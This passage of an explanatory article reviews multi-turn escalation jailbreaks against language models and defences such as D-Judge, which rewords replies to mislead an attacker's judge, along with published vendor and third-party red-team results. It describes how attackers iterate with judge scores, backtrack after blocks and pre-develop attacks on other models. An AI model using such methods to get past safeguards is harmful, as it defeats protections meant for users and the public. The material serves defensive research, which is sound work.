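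The check needs at least one extra model call per reply, and Backtranslation needs two, one to reconstruct the request and one to test it. A smaller model could do some of this with less compute. The check could also cause many needless refusals, because innocent requests depend on context too. If a novelist had spent an hour on a crime story, the check would judge her next question without the story. A service could instead run the check only when the conversation has become more serious over several turns, but it would need a monitor to detect this.

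### Misleading the attacker's judge

Automated escalation attacks usually rely on a judge model to measure their progress. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the judge's scores for successive replies, the attacker moves on to the next turn only when

sᵢ > max(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

and otherwise rewords the message and tries again. D-Judge attacks this loop. It is a small model that rewrites each reply before the user sees it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording so that a judge will rate it as more harmful. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other, and D-Judge tries again if they don't.

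The attacker may then mistake a harmless reply for a success and stop, or build the next message on a reply that made no real progress. Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's original reply was harmful when the attack ended, so the rewording could not distort the results. On GPT-4o, D-Judge reduced the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%.

They also tested D-Judge against attackers who knew about it, using X-Teaming, the attack that had held up best. Warning the attacker's judge that replies might have been reworded made little difference, and X-Teaming still succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Letting the attacker continue after an apparent success raised the rate to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% without D-Judge. The second test is more realistic, because a determined attacker who got a useless answer would keep going.

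D-Judge's effectiveness also depended on which model the attacker used as the judge. With GPT-4o and a four-level scoring scale, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4%. With GPT-5.4, it cut the rate only from 65.2% to 34.8%. D-Judge may therefore become less effective as attackers get better judges.

The defence also has weaknesses that rewording can't fix. A person who reads the replies herself doesn't need a judge's score. An attacker can also develop the whole series of messages on another model before sending it to the protected one, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge would probably not stop this. If the model writes something forbidden, D-Judge passes it on with its meaning intact, so a service would still need something else to block it. Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge and circuit breakers together protected a model better than either did alone.

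Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded less often with D-Judge even though it doesn't retrain the model to refuse more, so much of their earlier success must have come from searching for wording that works. However, the rewritten replies also became part of the model's context and may have made it more cautious, which would explain some of the drop.

D-Judge adds no refusals, but it slows every reply. Rewriting takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and an ordinary reply needs 1.5 rewrites on average, so a 400-token reply would take about three seconds longer. On a benchmark of conversations scored out of 10, GPT-4's average also dropped from 8.99 to 8.34, and its writing score from 9.65 to 8.25. Another model did the scoring, though, and D-Judge is designed to influence such judges. Results hardly changed on a test of following instructions that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Ordinary users would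 still receive harmless answers reworded to sound more harmful, which few companies would want in a product.

### What is known about current models

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include conversations in which a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model towards a harmful outcome, which is close to an escalation attack. Anthropic ran these tests without its extra production safeguards, and the model did about as well as Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although some of Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than the company wanted. Neither result suggests that models automatically get better at resisting over a whole conversation as they become more capable.

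Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service helped both models in single-turn and multi-turn tests. For Fable 5.1, a prompt that included these instructions raised the share of harmless responses to harmful single requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. The instructions did not warn specifically about gradual escalation, so the tests did not measure how well such a warning would work.

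In a harder test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the safeguarded model. The attacker could see when a safeguard had blocked it and return to an earlier point in the conversation, which removes any protection that a refusal in the context would give. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The goals were all cyberattacks, so the result may not extend to other subjects.

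Outside testers found few weaknesses. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan put 200 questions to Fable 5.1, half of them harmful and half dual-use, meaning useful for both good and bad purposes. It got useful information on two questions, both dual-use. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic commissioned much of the testing and published the findings itself.

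Claims from less formal testing are harder to assess. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its launch in June, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts as success.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, introduced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and results for 5.1 may not carry over to it. OpenAI's statement about longer trajectories likewise concerns GPT-6 Astra, not the newer GPT-6.2 models. There seem to be no comparable public results on gradual escalation for GPT-6.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Each company also uses its own test conversations and judges, so the published results can't show whose current model resists escalation best.
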